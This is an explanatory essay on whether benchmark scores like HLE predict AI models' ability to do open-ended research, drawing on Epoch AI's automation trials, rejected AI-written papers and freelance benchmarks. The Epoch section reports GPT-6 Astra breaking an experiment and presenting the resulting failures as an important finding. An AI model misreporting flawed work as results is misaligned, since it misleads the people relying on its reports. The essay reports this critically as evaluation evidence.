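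The study is limited because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Such disagreement could explain a narrow rejection, but it is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

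A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' shorter account on AI as Normal Technology, objected that the test measured the surrounding software as well as the model. This software manages the agent's time, budget and reviews, so a better version might prevent some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found nearly all the same faults. One badly designed program is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though better software could still help.

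Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes studies in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the models' advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. But those studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may choose better ideas.

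### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested newer models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded each piece of work against a list of what they would expect from a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

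In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models, although a researcher would be expected to notice that the experiment was broken.

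A second round in November covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor scored in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index did not predict the gap.

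An average of 82% is less useful than it sounds, because someone has to find and fix what the model missed. In a report with 50 requirements, that means nine misses. Fixing them may take ten minutes if they are all minor, but the work may have to start again if one of them is the choice of experiment. As Hong and colleagues warn, models may also earn most of their marks on the easier requirements, so the last 18 points could take much longer to gain than the first 82.

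Hong found that models doing the research tasks had faults similar to those of the agents that wrote the rejected papers. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking themselves. However, two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

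No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. HLE's difficulty filter works similarly on a larger scale. Removing one easy task does not explain the failures on the others, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will pass any of the remaining tasks, however good the models become.

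### Freelance projects and office work

Most paid work is less open-ended than research because a client or manager decides what to make, but the worker still has to interpret the request and judge when the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, which HLE's organisers cite, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent in the 2025 results could automate 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 managed 1.7%. About 46% of the failed projects were finished but below a professional standard, and another 36% were unfinished or in an unusable form.

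GPT-5 answered a quarter of HLE's questions but completed fewer than one freelance project in 50. The two rates are not directly comparable, but they show that exam knowledge alone was not enough to complete the projects. These results cannot be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable at long tasks.

For GDPval, which Riemer and Peter mention as an alternative to exams, professionals compare models' work with work by people. The tasks come with instructions and any files the worker needs, so GDPval tests the quality of the work much more than the choice of what to do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the strongest models will matter most in a few fields, and their benchmark, GDPx, covers 206 tasks in areas such as chip design,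 biology and law.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, but Fable 5.2 came first on both HLE and Epoch AI's tasks. So the choice of tasks can change which model looks best, even among tests meant to represent real work.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think that most tests of this cover only the parts of research with easily checked results.

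There is good reason to expect such a gap. A developer can have a model attempt a checkable problem thousands of times, mark the attempts with a program, and train the model towards whatever worked. Nobody can mark research projects as quickly and reliably. If an expert needs several days to judge one paper, judging a thousand attempts would take years of expert time.

AI reviewers might eventually remove this obstacle, since they rejected both weak papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues for many of the right reasons. But the study included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Before using an AI reviewer to train a model, developers would need to know that the reviewer also recognises good research.

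The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath leaves almost no room for a higher score, while the best average on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. If Epoch AI kept the tasks the same, the difference between the FrontierMath score and the Epoch AI average shrank. The real gap may not have shrunk, because models went on to solve problems much harder than any on FrontierMath. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests over several years, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and that it could influence their research.

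Some people who have used the newest models are more impressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after giving it a series of ambitious jobs, including a piece of original academic research that he found interesting and useful. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern usually works on a question that a supervisor has chosen, so Pachocki could be right even if the gap is large. Mollick's example challenges Kapoor and colleagues more directly, but it is one project, and Mollick both chose the task and judged the result.

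The size of the gap affects how much AI can speed up research as a whole. Suppose that half the time on a project goes into work that AI can do 100 times faster, and the other half into choosing questions and judging results, which AI cannot speed up at all. The project would take 50.5% as long as before, so it would be only about twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument about AI research in particular. The argument would be much weaker if models also became good at choosing questions and judging results.

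### Whether HLE scores would have predicted this

HLE's organisers wrote that a high score alone would not suggest autonomous research ability. The mathematical results of 2026 do not contradict this, because the evidence of that ability came from the proofs and not from the exam. But the results do refute a stronger claim that people sometimes attach to the warning, that a system good at exams cannot do original research.

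No HLE score has been published for the internal OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture or for the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm, so nobody could have used a score to predict either result. Other results came from models that the public can use. Fable 5, released in June, had scored 59.0% on HLE without tools. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated its main ideas. That model is second on HLE-Diamond. Mowshowitz says that Fable 5.2, the leader on HLE, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

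The released models that made discoveries also did well on the exam. This is weak evidence for a connection, because the newest models lead on almost every test.

In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview had just passed 50%, a careful forecaster could reasonably have expected models with so much knowledge to contribute to research soon. HLE gave particular reason to expect this in mathematics, its largest subject. But the best score had risen from 25% to 38% to 57% in eight months, and nothing about those scores showed when discoveries would begin. The forecaster also could not have predicted from the exam that models would settle famous conjectures within months and still write poor research papers.

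A high HLE score has so far been a poor indicator of readiness for open-ended research. The two leading models on HLE-Diamond were among the six that Epoch AI tested in November, and neither met Epoch's standard on any task. They would probably have been very helpful, though, with a precisely stated mathematical problem.

A proper test would compare models of about the same age, so that general progress could not explain the results. Researchers could give 20 such models HLE, then give each one 30 unpublished research projects and see whether the models with higher HLE scores wrote better papers. At $3,000 per project, the 600 attempts would cost up to $1.8 million, excluding experiments and reviewers. Problems like First Proof's would be much cheaper, but they would test only whether HLE predicts success on questions someone else has already chosen.
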